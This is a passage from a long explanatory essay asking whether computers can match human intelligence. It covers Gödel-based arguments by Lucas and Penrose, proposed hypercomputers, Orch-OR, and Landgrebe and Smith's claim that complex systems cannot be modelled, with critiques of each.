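2. Human methods of proof are sound, so F is sound. Adding "I am F" to F as an axiom gives a larger system, F′, which must also be sound if the supposition is true.
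3. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just derived that sentence from the supposition that I am F, and F′ is supposed to include reasoning of this kind.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

The new argument is better than Lucas's because the mathematician does not have to inspect F and find it sound, or know which system human reasoning follows. Chalmers saw no obvious flaw in it at first, but eventually traced the problem to the assumption, in step 2, that mathematicians can be certain their own methods are sound.

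He showed that this certainty leads to a contradiction even without the supposition "I am F". Suppose a reasoner knows elementary arithmetic, draws simple inferences, is aware of its own beliefs and is certain that they are consistent. Gödel's method yields a sentence S that is equivalent to "I do not believe S". The reasoner can work out that if it believed S, it would also believe that it believed S, and so would have contradictory beliefs. Because it is certain that its beliefs are consistent, it concludes that it does not believe S. But that conclusion is equivalent to S, so the reasoner now believes S and has contradicted itself. This argument does not depend on whether the reasoner is a machine, so Penrose cannot simply blame his contradiction on the supposition that human reasoning is computable.

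Penrose answered by limiting the argument to assertions that a particular program never halts. The sentence "I do not believe S" is not of this form, so Chalmers's contradiction does not arise. Penrose imagined a non-computable reasoner that asserts all and only the true statements of this kind, and that can trust itself without inconsistency. This example works, but the mathematician in Penrose's argument also has to reason about "I am F" and about the soundness of F′, and neither is a statement about halting. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, finds that the argument seems to require an unrestricted notion of truth, which makes its premises inconsistent. The usual restrictions on this notion either break the argument or add assumptions that a mechanist need not accept.

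Feferman's review also listed several technical errors in Penrose's account of the theorems. Penrose accepted the corrections, and Feferman himself thought they did not affect the main argument.

### Machines that make mistakes

Turing thought the theorems had little bearing on intelligence. In a 1947 lecture, quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*, he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". Gödel's theorems restrict a machine that asserts only what it has proved, but they do not apply in the same way to a machine that guesses and takes back its wrong guesses.

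A simple program illustrates the difference. It labels every program "never halts" by default, runs them all a few steps at a time, and changes the label to "halts" for any program that stops. Each label is eventually correct. This covers the consistency of every formal system, since a system is consistent exactly if a search for a contradiction in it never halts. The final labels are limit-computable, meaning that they settle on the right answer, although nobody can tell in general when they have settled. No formal system can prove all the true statements of the form "this program never halts" without also proving some false ones.

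Lucas maintained that a fallible, self-correcting machine would still be subject to Gödel's results, because its rules for correcting itself would be definite. That is true of the statements it can prove once and for all, but not of the opinions it finally settles on. He also argued that people differ from inconsistent machines because people give up a principle that leads to a contradiction, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. But a program can also give up such a principle. Lucas was right that some policies for choosing what to give up are arbitrary, such as rejecting the longer of two conflicting proofs, but that objection applies only to programs that use those policies.

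Penrose considered mistakes irrelevant because mathematicians can correct them. His claim is about an ideal standard, what people could prove in principle. He allowed that individuals, and even the mathematical community, may fall well short of that standard, and that it might seem reasonable to regard them as computational even if the ideal is not. But he could not see how a merely computational being could strive towards a non-computable ideal. The guessing program is a small example of how this can happen, since each of its steps is computable and its guesses approach a set of truths that no machine can list.

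Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that an idealised mathematician outdoes every machine. Koellner notes that his idealised mathematician knows logical truths with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Real mathematicians will only ever produce a finite list of theorems, and for any finite list there is a machine that can print it. The argument therefore leaves open whether an AI system could match or exceed every mathematician who ever lives.

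### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel was more careful than Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture he concluded that either the human mind, even within pure mathematics, "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are problems about whole-number solutions to polynomial equations that no human proof could settle, or both.

Suppose some machine prints exactly the arithmetical statements that people could ever prove. People can prove only truths, so the machine prints only truths, and by the first incompleteness theorem there is a true statement that it never prints. People cannot prove this statement, because the machine prints everything they can prove. They cannot disprove it either, because it is true. So if the mind is a machine in this sense, some problems are absolutely unsolvable.

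The disjunction avoids the objections that defeat Lucas because it doesn't require anyone to identify the machine or recognise that it is sound. Gödel called it a "mathematically established fact", and Reinhardt proved a formal version in EAT. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (Koellner 2018) proves it again in a system with the more general notions of truth and provability that Penrose's new argument requires. The proof still assumes that there is a definite set of statements that people could prove in principle, and that all of them are true. Feferman quotes George Boolos's commentary on Gödel's lecture. Boolos thought it far from obvious what it means to say that a mind is a finite machine.

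Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no problem is absolutely unsolvable, but he did not think he could prove either claim. He hoped that solving the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth, would one day provide a proof. Lucas counts Gödel as an ally because of his belief about the mind, but the disjunction does not support that belief. It is equally compatible with people and machines sharing the same limit. In that case, Gödel remarked, we would mistake our inability to understand our own workings for a lack of limits. The mind could also surpass every machine and still be unable to solve some problems. Examples will not settle the matter, because anyone who proved that a particular truth was unprovable by people would thereby have proved it.

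### What AI proofs change

Penrose and Feferman disagreed about Gödel's theorem but agreed about how mathematicians work. Feferman observed that mathematicians find proofs through heuristic reasoning, insight and inspiration, rather than by searching through all possible proofs in order. He thought that machines could not share the understanding this involves. As a prediction about what machines could do, this has held up poorly. By the Hindustan Times' count, AI has solved hundreds of long-standing open problems since September 2026, including the Riemann hypothesis, whose proof is too long for anyone to have found by listing all the possibilities. A computable process can evidently do whatever insight does in finding a proof.

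These proofs don't affect the logical claim, because each one is carried out inside a formal system. When software checks a proof written in Lean, it verifies that the theorem follows from Lean's axioms and rules. If those are consistent, they have a Gödel sentence that can't be proved in Lean, however many other theorems are. Lucas could therefore accept all the AI results of 2026 without changing his argument, since he never denied that a machine could do any particular piece of mathematics.

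His defenders have never produced an arithmetical truth that people can establish and that some specified AI system demonstrably cannot. To find one by Gödel's method, they would have to prove that the system was consistent, and a second machine could check their proof and draw the same conclusion. Language models can also work through Gödel's reasoning about Peano arithmetic and conclude, for the same reasons a student would, that the Gödel sentence is true. Lucas allowed in 1961 that a very complex artificial system might one day get such questions right, but said that it would then be a mind and no longer a machine in the relevant sense. That concession makes the claim that no machine can do it partly a matter of definition. A computer running a language model performs only computable operations, whether or not we call it a mind.

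## Could physics or the brain compute what a Turing machine cannot?

If minds depend on brains, a mind that could compute what no Turing machine can would need a physical process that no Turing machine can simulate. The arguments of Lucas and Penrose do not establish that people have this ability, but such a process might still exist. If the physical Church–Turing thesis is false, somebody could in principle build a hypercomputer, and the brain might already be one. Theorists have designed several hypercomputers on paper. The mathematics is mostly sound, but each design depends on doubtful physical assumptions.

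### Oracles and endless computations

In his 1938 doctoral thesis, Turing described an early design, a Turing machine that can consult an "oracle". The oracle is a black box that answers questions no Turing machine can, such as whether a given program halts. As *Hypercomputation* notes, Turing did not indicate how to build one. In 1999, Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot illustrated the idea with a number τ, whose *n*th binary digit is 1 if the *n*th program in a list of all programs halts and 0 if it does not. A capacitor holding exactly τ units of charge would store the answer to every halting question. But reading the 300th answer would require measuring the charge to about one part in 10⁹⁰. Charge also comes in whole electrons, so no real capacitor can store that many digits.

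Ord and Kieu, in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation*, describe how an accelerating Turing machine would solve the halting problem without stored answers. Its first step takes half a second and each later step takes half as long as the one before, so it completes infinitely many steps in one second. The machine simulates a program and marks a special square if the program stops. If the square is still blank after one second, the program runs forever.

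Some critics argued that the diagonal argument makes an accelerating Turing machine self-contradictory. Ord and Kieu reply that a contradiction arises only if a machine can reverse the verdicts of machines of its own type. To do this, an accelerating machine would have to mark its square exactly when another accelerating machine left its square blank. It cannot, because it would have to check infinitely many steps first and would have no step left to make the mark. The design is therefore consistent, but it is hard to reconcile with physics. If the squares were a centimetre wide, the head would have to move faster than light by the 35th step.

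General relativity might allow an observer to learn the result of an endless computation after a finite wait, without the computer speeding up. Time passes at different rates along different paths. In some solutions of Einstein's equations, known as Malament–Hogarth spacetimes, a computer could run forever along one path while an observer elsewhere waited only a finite time. A signal from any point on the computer's path could reach the observer by the end of that wait. The computer sends a signal if the program halts, so if none has arrived by then, the program never halts. Shagrir and Pitowsky (2003), in *Physical hypercomputation and the Church-Turing thesis*, describe a device of this kind that is compatible with general relativity.

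Being compatible with one theory is a fairly weak test. The forum discussion *Can somebody explain this to me?* raises several objections. The computer would need unlimited memory, since one with a fixed memory must eventually halt or repeat itself. It would also have to run forever without breaking. Any heat it gave off over an infinite time would reach the observer within a finite time, and that much energy could destroy the spacetime on which the design depends. Some of these objections have partial answers. For example, a computer that never erases information need not, in principle, give off heat.

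One contributor also listed assumptions that together would rule out every hypercomputer: the laws of physics are computable and cover everything, the state of the universe at one time fixes its state at all others, and finite precision about that state is enough for accurate prediction. A Turing machine could then simulate any device in the universe, so none could be a hypercomputer, which by definition computes something a Turing machine cannot. The argument does not apply to Malament–Hogarth spacetimes, because in them the state at one time does not determine everything else. The strong cosmic censorship hypothesis would exclude these spacetimes for the same reason.

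### Neural networks with exact weights

Siegelmann and Sontag (1993) introduced the design that most resembles a brain, a neural network whose weights are exact real numbers. It has a fixed number of neurons, each holding a value between 0 and 1. At every step, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values of the neurons and inputs connected to it, adds a constant, and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. What the network can compute depends on its weights and on how noisy it is.

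| Weights | Noise | Yes-or-no problems the network can solve |
|---|---|---|
| whole numbers | none | those a finite automaton can solve |
| rational numbers | none | those a Turing machine can solve |
| exact real numbers | none | all of them, given exponential time |
| exact real numbers | slight, within fixed bounds | at most those a finite automaton can solve |
| exact real numbers | Gaussian | only those that depend, for long inputs, on the last few symbols |

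The result for whole numbers appears in *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018). With rational weights, a few neurons can hold an unlimited tape because a single value can have any number of digits. For example, a neuron can store the bits 1, 0, 1 as 0.313 in base 4, where the digit 3 represents a 1 and the digit 1 represents a 0. To remove the first bit, the network multiplies the value by 4 and subtracts the first digit. To add a bit at the front, it adds the new digit to the value and divides the sum by 4. Two such values can hold the parts of the tape to the left and right of a Turing machine's head. *Neural and Super-Turing Computing* (Siegelmann, 2003) reports a network of 886 neurons that can compute everything a Turing machine can.

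Suppose one weight contains the digits of τ in the same code. The network can copy the weight into a neuron, remove digits until it reaches the *n*th, and output whether program *n* halts. A different weight could encode the answers to any other set of yes-or-no questions. Finding the right digit may take time exponential in the length of the question, because there are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits.

When limited to polynomial time, the network is equivalent to a Turing machine that receives an advice string. The string can be anything of polynomial length, but it must be the same for all inputs of a given length. The network can still solve some uncomputable problems, such as those whose answer depends only on the input's length. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) details how the amount of advice corresponds to the amount of information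 in the network's weights.

The logician Martin Davis thought this correspondence explained Siegelmann's result. In *Precision and Turing-computability* (2002), he argued that the weights are in effect inputs, so it is unsurprising that Siegelmann gets arbitrary outputs by allowing arbitrary inputs. Somebody or something must already have solved the halting problem in order to set the weight to τ.

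Siegelmann replies that physical constants have their effects whether or not we have measured them. The planets, for example, move according to the exact strength of gravity. She also proved that the first *q* steps of a computation depend only on a number of digits proportional to *q*, so a network could learn further digits of its weights as it runs. But an unknown constant is useful only if its digits encode the answers to a problem. Almost every real number is uncomputable, and almost none encodes anything of interest. Learning the digits helps only if the data come from an uncomputable source, because a computable learning rule applied to computable data produces computable weights.

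In *The Broad Conception of Computation*, Copeland defends hypercomputation on more general grounds. He describes several notional machines that compute more than Turing machines can, and blames a misreading of Turing for the belief that no machine could. If he is right, logic cannot settle in advance whether hypercomputers are possible, and the question belongs to physics. Davis could accept this and still maintain that the real-weight network only looks up its answers.

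### What noise does

Noise is a more serious problem for these networks than Davis's criticism. In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen considered systems with states in a bounded region and noise that spreads each state smoothly over others. The systems could make errors, but the probability of a right answer had to exceed one half by some fixed margin. Such a system can do no more than a finite automaton, however slight the noise, even with exact real weights and unlimited time. Noise turns each state into a probability distribution, and in a bounded region only finitely many of these distributions can lead to reliably different answers. Digits of τ beyond a certain point therefore have no usable effect.

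Gaussian noise is worse because it occasionally moves the network's state a long way. In *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, Maass and Sontag proved that a recurrent network with such noise cannot reliably detect whether a long string began with a 0, though it can detect whether the string ended with one. At each step, the new state has a probability of at least *c* of being unrelated to the old one, so the influence of an early symbol is multiplied by at most 1 − *c*. If *c* is 1%, less than 1/20,000 of that influence remains after 1,000 steps.

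These theorems rule out the endless digits of a noisy quantity as a source of extra computational power. They still allow brains and noisy circuits to be powerful computers. A laptop is also a finite automaton, and error correction can make *c* so small that the forgetting would take longer than anyone will ever run the machine. The theorems also concern systems of fixed size, whereas a person can always add memory by using another notebook.

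Siegelmann accepts that noise of this kind can reduce a network to a finite automaton or less, but points out that another kind of randomness can add power. If a network with rational weights contains a neuron that acts as a biased coin, with an uncomputable probability *p* of heads, the network can estimate *p* by tossing the coin many times and use the digits of *p* as advice. Each further binary digit takes about four times as many tosses, and *p* must never drift and must already contain the answers. A fair coin adds no such power, because if a machine using one is right at least two-thirds of the time, a Turing machine can work through the possible sequences of tosses and give the more common answer.

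### Recognising a hypercomputer

If a hypercomputer existed, it would be difficult to prove that it was one. In *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, Davis imagined a machine whose engineers guarantee that it prints an uncomputable sequence of numbers. Observers would only ever see finitely many of the numbers, and any finite sequence can be the start of both computable and uncomputable sequences. An ordinary computer could print the same numbers from a table in its memory.

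Testers could check only some of a supposed halting oracle's answers. If the oracle reports that a program stops, a tester can run the program and perhaps see it stop. If it reports that the program runs forever, the tester needs a proof, which an ordinary computer searching through proofs would eventually find too. The oracle would be worth having for the cases that nobody can prove, but nobody could check a report of "runs forever" in those cases.

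The same difficulty applies to calculators, since no finite number of tests shows that a calculator would multiply every pair of numbers correctly if it had enough memory. People trust calculators because they know how calculators work, and they could likewise trust a hypercomputer if a well-tested physical theory implied that it would work. A long record of correct answers would be weaker evidence, especially now that ordinary AI systems have solved hundreds of open problems.

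The same reasoning applies to people. *Hypercomputation* considers a complete record of everything a person takes in and does over a lifetime. The record is finite, so some Turing machine could reproduce it, even if only by using an enormous lookup table. No feat of intelligence could therefore show that the brain is a hypercomputer, although this leaves open how the brain works. The evidence would have to come from physics or neuroscience. Davis wrote in *The Myth of Hypercomputation* that there was every reason to believe that brains execute algorithms. He said it was unknown whether they do anything more, but that Ockham's razor favoured the view that they do not.

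### Quantum collapse in the brain

Penrose concluded from Gödel's theorem that mathematical understanding is not computable, so he looked for a physical process that could be responsible for it and chose the collapse of quantum states. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several states, but a measurement yields only one result, and standard quantum theory gives only the probability of each result. Penrose proposed that gravity causes the collapse. A superposition of two arrangements of mass would last for a time of about ħ/*E*, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and *E* is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the arrangements. The superposition collapses sooner if more mass is involved or the arrangements are further apart.

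The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this happens in microtubules, protein tubes about 25 nanometres wide that help give cells their shape. He and Penrose developed the theory of orchestrated objective reduction (Orch-OR) in the 1990s. In this theory, proteins in the microtubules of many neurons enter a joint superposition and stay in it until they reach Penrose's threshold, for example after 25 milliseconds. Each collapse would be a moment of conscious experience, and its outcome would follow a non-random rule that no Turing machine can compute. Penrose has not specified the rule.

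Many physicists doubt that a warm, wet brain could sustain such states. Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that collisions with ions and water molecules would destroy a superposition in a microtubule within about 10⁻¹³ seconds. The theory requires it to last tens of milliseconds, about eleven orders of magnitude longer. Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a superposition whose masses were much further apart than in theirs. Their own figures gave a time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. To reach tens of milliseconds, they had to assume that ordered water and the surrounding gel shield the microtubules, and nobody has shown that such shielding preserves quantum states for that long in living neurons.

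Physicists have also tested whether gravity collapses quantum states. Lajos Diósi's version of the idea predicts that charged particles emit faint radiation. An experiment under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy found no sign of it, and in 2021 Sandro Donadi and colleagues reported that this ruled out the simplest form of the model. Penrose's own version does not predict the radiation, so the experiment does not rule it out.

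Experiments with anaesthetics test the role of microtubules more directly. In 2024 Sana Khan, Michael Wiest and colleagues gave rats 0.75 milligrams per kilogram of epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, and then had them breathe 4% isoflurane, an anaesthetic gas. With the drug, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the righting reflex, the tendency to turn back over when placed on their backs. The effect was large, at 1.9 standard deviations, and tolerance from repeated exposure to the gas did not explain it. Wiest argued in 2025 that this and other findings support a quantum theory of consciousness.

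The result is some evidence that isoflurane acts partly through microtubules. But a drug that stabilises microtubules could also affect how neurons transport materials internally or how they signal, without any lasting quantum state. Even proof of such a state would not show that the brain does anything uncomputable, because a Turing machine can calculate the behaviour of an ordinary quantum system to any accuracy, though perhaps very slowly. Someone would also have to show that collapse departs from the probabilities of standard quantum theory and follows an uncomputable rule. The rat experiment was not designed to test this, and no finite set of collapses could prove it without a theory that specified the rule.

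### Bringsjord's argument

In *General Intelligence and Hypercomputation*, the cognitive scientist Selmer Bringsjord (2009) offers two pieces of empirical evidence that people hypercompute. One is that no machine had yet disproved Descartes' prediction that none would use language as people do or act sensibly in all the situations of life. That was a fair observation in 2009, but language models now converse fluently and handle a very wide range of tasks. Their remaining weaknesses do not suggest that the ability they lack is uncomputable.

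The other is that mathematicians reason about uncomputable functions and the machines that would compute them, using formal schemes that Turing machines cannot represent directly. But reasoning about a function is different from computing it. The proof that the halting problem is undecidable is a finite text about an uncomputable function, and ordinary software can check it. Mathematicians also describe infinite objects in finite notation, which a computer can manipulate. Bringsjord expected the reply that AI would find ways to re-express these schemes, and languages such as Lean largely do so, at least for proofs.

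Bringsjord and colleagues had offered a more precise argument in 2006, based on the busy beaver problem. The problem is to find which Turing machine with *n* states prints the most 1s, among those that start on a blank tape and eventually halt, and how many it prints. No Turing machine can solve this for every *n*, but people have found the answers for small *n* one after another. If finding the answer for *n* always enables people to find it for *n* + 1, they can solve a problem that no Turing machine can.

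Progress so far gives little support to that assumption. Researchers had settled the four-state case by 1983 but settled the five-state case only in 2024, using extensive computer searches and a proof checker. Logicians have also built a machine with fewer than 750 states that halts only if the standard axioms of set theory are inconsistent. To find the answer for that many states, people would have to know that the axioms are consistent, which is the same difficulty Lucas's argument ran into.

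### Is anything in nature non-computable?

Copeland wrote that it would be "one of the great astonishments of science" if nature never went beyond what Turing machines can compute. In *The Future of Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind podcast episode from late 2025, Demis Hassabis, the company's head, said that nobody had yet found anything non-computable in the universe. He guessed that Turing machines might be able to model everything in it, and said he would work on that assumption until physicists showed otherwise.

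Taken literally, the remark needs a qualification. According to *Turing's Titanic Machine?*, Cristian Calude and Karl Svozil showed that quantum randomness is uncomputable under reasonable assumptions. No program could print an endless series of quantum coin tosses in advance, though the tosses would not solve any problem. The remark is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Any finite set of measurements fits some computable law, so nobody could have found something non-computable from measurements alone. The better evidence is that physicists can use their well-tested theories to calculate predictions as accurately as they like, with possible exceptions such as the black-hole computers. Another possible exception comes from the logician Georg Kreisel, who speculated in 1970 that repeated collisions between bodies moving under Newton's laws might compute an uncomputable function.

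Hassabis's own examples mostly concern tractability. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he explains that an average protein could take roughly 10³⁰⁰ shapes, and that checking them all would take longer than the age of the universe. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 known structures which shapes were plausible, and can predict a new protein's structure in seconds. The search was enormous but finite, so the problem was always computable. On the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, 2025), he conjectured that classical learning algorithms can efficiently model any pattern found in nature, because natural systems have survived some kind of selection and therefore have structure to learn. He allowed that factoring large numbers might be an exception, and that chaotic systems could be difficult.

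Walczak, in *Demis Hassabis Is Wrong About Computability*, objects that there is no recipe for answering many questions people care about, such as whether a joke will be funny or a line of research is worth pursuing. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could discover a surprising move because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it could test moves in simulated games. Nobody can simulate how the world will respond to something new, yet people often sense which new ideas will work, by a mechanism we do not understand.

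Walczak concedes that Hassabis is making a claim about physics, and Walczak's examples do not contradict it. A comedian has no infallible method either, and tests new jokes on small audiences to see which get a laugh. We cannot write down how people make such judgements, but that does not show that no program could make them. Walczak describes a world that is hard to model and a shortage of feedback, and both problems can arise in a fully computable system.

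## Is human intelligence too complex to model, even if nothing in it is uncomputable?

The brain could obey computable laws and still be impossible to reproduce, if nobody could ever describe it well enough to write the program. Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith believe this is the case. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they conclude that no machine will ever have general intelligence, even at the level of a crow.

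Both are materialists, who hold that the mind obeys the laws of physics, so they have no need for an exotic process of the kind Penrose looked for. They argue that a computer can only run mathematical models, so engineering human-level intelligence would require a model that predicts the behaviour of the human nervous system well enough to reproduce it in software. But the nervous system is a complex system, and in their view nobody can build such a model of a complex system.

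Landgrebe and Smith attribute seven features to complex systems, which the philosopher Simon (2023) lists in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*. The parts change over time, and so does the boundary between the system and its surroundings. Different kinds of part interact in different ways, and several physical forces act at once. A supply of energy stops the system from settling down. The system is chaotic, so tiny differences grow into large ones, and it is non-ergodic, which matters most for their argument about machine learning. Living organisms have all seven features. Simon (2024) explains in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* that Landgrebe and Smith count an imperfect model as adequate if its errors do not matter for the purpose at hand.

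The book compares general AI to a perpetual motion machine and calls it impossible in the same sense as solving the halting problem. In a later essay, *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) instead say that a complex system's behaviour need not be uncomputable once its workings are known, but that nobody can obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions. They call this "in-practice unobtainability", yet they still conclude that no machine will ever achieve general intelligence.

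### Averages that mislead

A process is ergodic, roughly, if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. For example, rolling one die a thousand times and rolling a thousand dice once each will both give an average close to 3.5. In a non-ergodic process the two averages differ, or the average over time never settles.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a wager described by the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. But over many rounds a single player has about as many wins as losses. A win and a loss together multiply the player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the player loses about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

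After two rounds, a player who starts with $100 has $225, $90, $90 or $36, each with the same probability. The average is $110.25, but three of the four outcomes are losses. After 1,000 rounds, only about one player in 7,000 is ahead, but the average still grows because those few have won enormous amounts.

Yet the wager is easy to model. Anyone who records one player's wins and losses can estimate the two multipliers and their probabilities, and then calculate every player's prospects. Landgrebe and Smith respond that the example does not apply to real complex systems, because those systems lack recurring patterns. Their argument therefore depends on the absence of such patterns, which non-ergodicity alone does not establish.

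### Learning from the past

Statistical theory gives conditions under which a neural network with low error on its training examples will also have low error on new cases. The standard guarantees assume that the training examples and the new cases come from the same probability distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this assumption always fails for human behaviour and the world people live in, because new kinds of situation keep arising and the training data never cover them. This mismatch is called distribution shift. Conversation is a central example in their book. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) quotes their explanation that speakers can do something new at every stage, so there is no stable distribution from which to draw adequate samples.

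Non-ergodicity is different from distribution shift, however. Suppose somebody picks one of two coins with different biases at random and tosses it forever. The process is non-ergodic because the long-run share of heads depends on which coin was picked, but the early tosses are an excellent guide to the later ones. Conversely, a model trained only on summer temperatures could fail in winter even if temperatures follow exactly the same cycle every year.

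Distribution shift is a common cause of failure in machine learning. But even without a guarantee, a system can succeed in a new situation if it has learned something that still holds there. Simon's example is NASA's DART mission, which deliberately changed an asteroid's path. Nobody had data from earlier missions of that kind, but the laws of motion were the same. The asteroid was a fairly simple case, and nobody can predict the weather a month ahead. But general intelligence cannot require that ability, because people are intelligent without it.

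People face the same shifting world with only finite experience. Landgrebe and Smith say the brain can respond adequately to new situations without any preparation, and that this ability is intelligence. As materialists, they must accept that some physical mechanism makes this possible, and that the mechanism is the product of a finite past, including evolution and the person's own life. If finite experience could never prepare a system for new situations, people could not cope with them either. To exempt the brain, Landgrebe and Smith need a reason why no program could do what this mechanism does.

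In their book, they argue that a program can only model predictable systems, because it is a process of the computer it runs on, which is itself predictable. Simon replies that this confuses a model with the thing it models. He also points to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. A computer can run it easily, but people often have to run it to find out what it will do. Even the training of neural networks is non-ergodic, because it can get stuck in different places depending on where it starts.

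### What the theorems about networks and physics show

Some defenders of AI appeal to the universal approximation theorems, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved in 1989. A network with a single layer of units between its input and output can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, if the inputs stay within fixed bounds and the layer is large enough. With one input, a pair of units can produce a bump that is close to zero outside a short interval. Enough bumps of the right heights, side by side, can approximate any continuous curve. If intelligent behaviour is a continuous function from inputs to outputs, some network can approximate it too.

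Landgrebe and Smith object that the theorems do not establish whether training will find the right weights. They are correct. Ordinary training fails on parity, for example. They also note that the theorems cover only inputs within the bounds, whereas the world keeps producing inputs outside them. A network that fits a curve perfectly between 0 and 10 may output any value at 20.

Their other objection is that a changing world may provide no stable function to approximate. This is less convincing, because the input can include the history. The correct answer to "Who is the prime minister?" changes after an election, but the correct answer based on a particular day's newspaper stays the same. Likewise, a language model can get current information from the text in its context window while its weights stay fixed. However, long histories hardly ever repeat exactly, so the network has to generalise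 from similar ones, and the theorems do not show that it will.

Deutsch's principle, that a universal quantum computer can simulate any finite physical system, seems to provide a more direct argument. If the brain is such a system, a computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture, and that applying it to the brain would require the equations and initial state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and of the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information. This is a good objection to treating the principle as a method for building AI, but it does not show that a useful simulation has to follow every particle.

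They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events and would not predict an open environment. But the brain does not predict its environment in that way either. A simulation that did everything a person's brain does would converse and solve problems as well as that person, so it would have general intelligence.

### Does AI have to copy a brain?

Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith's book shows only practical difficulty. A method for modelling complex systems well enough may exist even if mathematicians don't know of one. Landgrebe and Smith have no proof about complex systems comparable to the one about the halting problem. They examine existing methods and argue that each one fails. They say that a successful method would require an advance even greater than the invention of calculus,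 and that Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought this advance would never come. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

This objection succeeds against the book's claim of mathematical impossibility, and the essay comes close to accepting it when it discusses what is unobtainable in practice. A practical obstacle may still last a very long time, but its size depends on what engineers are trying to build, and Rapaport denies that they need to copy a brain. He compares the argument to saying that we can reach the moon only by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough.

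He also accuses them of demanding a perfect model, when people act on partial ones. Human drivers are not perfectly safe, for example, so a self-driving car could be good enough if it had fewer serious accidents than they do. The accusation is partly unfair, since their definition of an adequate model allows errors. They reply that their argument does not depend on perfection, because nobody knows how to emulate even a parrot's response to a new situation, exactly or approximately. That reply still assumes that engineers would have to start by modelling the parrot.

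Simon makes a similar point about hurricanes. Predicting when and where a particular hurricane will reach land is much harder than building a simulation that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Likewise, a copy of one person's mind would have to match that person, whereas a general AI would only have to be another system with human-level intelligence. The difficulty of copying a mind matters to people who hope to upload their own to computers, but it is much less relevant to AI.

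Copying even a small nervous system can be hard. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped all the connections between them, but Astral Codex Ten noted in 2023 that nobody could yet model its behaviour. Developers have nevertheless trained networks on examples to produce programs that converse and prove theorems. They did this without first having a model that predicts what a person will say next in any situation, and they often cannot predict what the finished system will do.

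Rapaport quotes the book's claim that mastery of language is both necessary and sufficient for general AI. In 2024 he thought that language models only appeared to understand, and that statistical learning might have to be combined with other methods. Whether today's models have mastered language depends on what "mastered" means, but their fluency is hard to reconcile with the book's expectation that conversation machines were bound to fail.

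### Goals and new uses

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, the biologist Johannes Jaeger (2023) argues that the important difference between living things and algorithms is how living things are organised. A cell makes the enzymes and membranes that keep it alive, and needs them to make more. An organism therefore has a goal that nobody gave it, which is to go on existing, while an algorithm's goals come from its programmers or users. Jaeger includes setting one's own goals in the definition of general intelligence, and concludes that no algorithm of the present kind could be generally intelligent.

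The conclusion does not follow if intelligence is defined only by what a system does. A machine that could achieve almost any goal people gave it would then be generally intelligent, even if it had no goals of its own. It could also choose intermediate goals, as a chess program does when it attacks a piece to win the game. Jaeger accepts that algorithms may outdo people at particular cognitive tasks and that computers can simulate processes that produce themselves, but thinks such simulations would leave something out. In *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues go further than Landgrebe and Smith and describe cognition as fundamentally not computational.

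Jaeger also argues that organisms, unlike algorithms, have to work out what the problem is. They live in what he calls a large world, where information is scarce and ambiguous. An algorithm operates in a small world, where its data and instructions have already defined everything. In 2022 Andrea Roli, Jaeger and the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman applied this idea to the uses of objects. A screwdriver can also open a tin of paint, hold a door ajar or scratch a message on a wall, and nobody could list all its uses in advance. They concluded that algorithms cannot handle such uses, and that only organisms can take advantage of new ones.

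*A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) explains Kauffman's earlier idea of the "adjacent possible", which contains everything one step away from what now exists. It keeps growing because each change opens up new possibilities. In chemistry, it contains the molecules that one more reaction could produce, and once these exist, further molecules come within reach.

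It may well be impossible to list every use of a screwdriver, but that doesn't rule out an algorithm that finds new ones. A program can generate things that are not on any list it was given, just as a few rules of grammar can generate endlessly many sentences. People do not carry a complete list of uses in their heads either. The hard part is telling which ideas would work, which takes knowledge of materials and forces, or a chance to try them out.

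Researchers already ask models to do this. *CreativityBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can repurpose objects, includes a prompt for six uses of a single part of an object, one normal and five for emergencies. The model must also say when each use would fail, for instance because the material is too hard or the user lacks the strength. Its answers may be wrong or unoriginal, but the programmers do not have to supply the uses.

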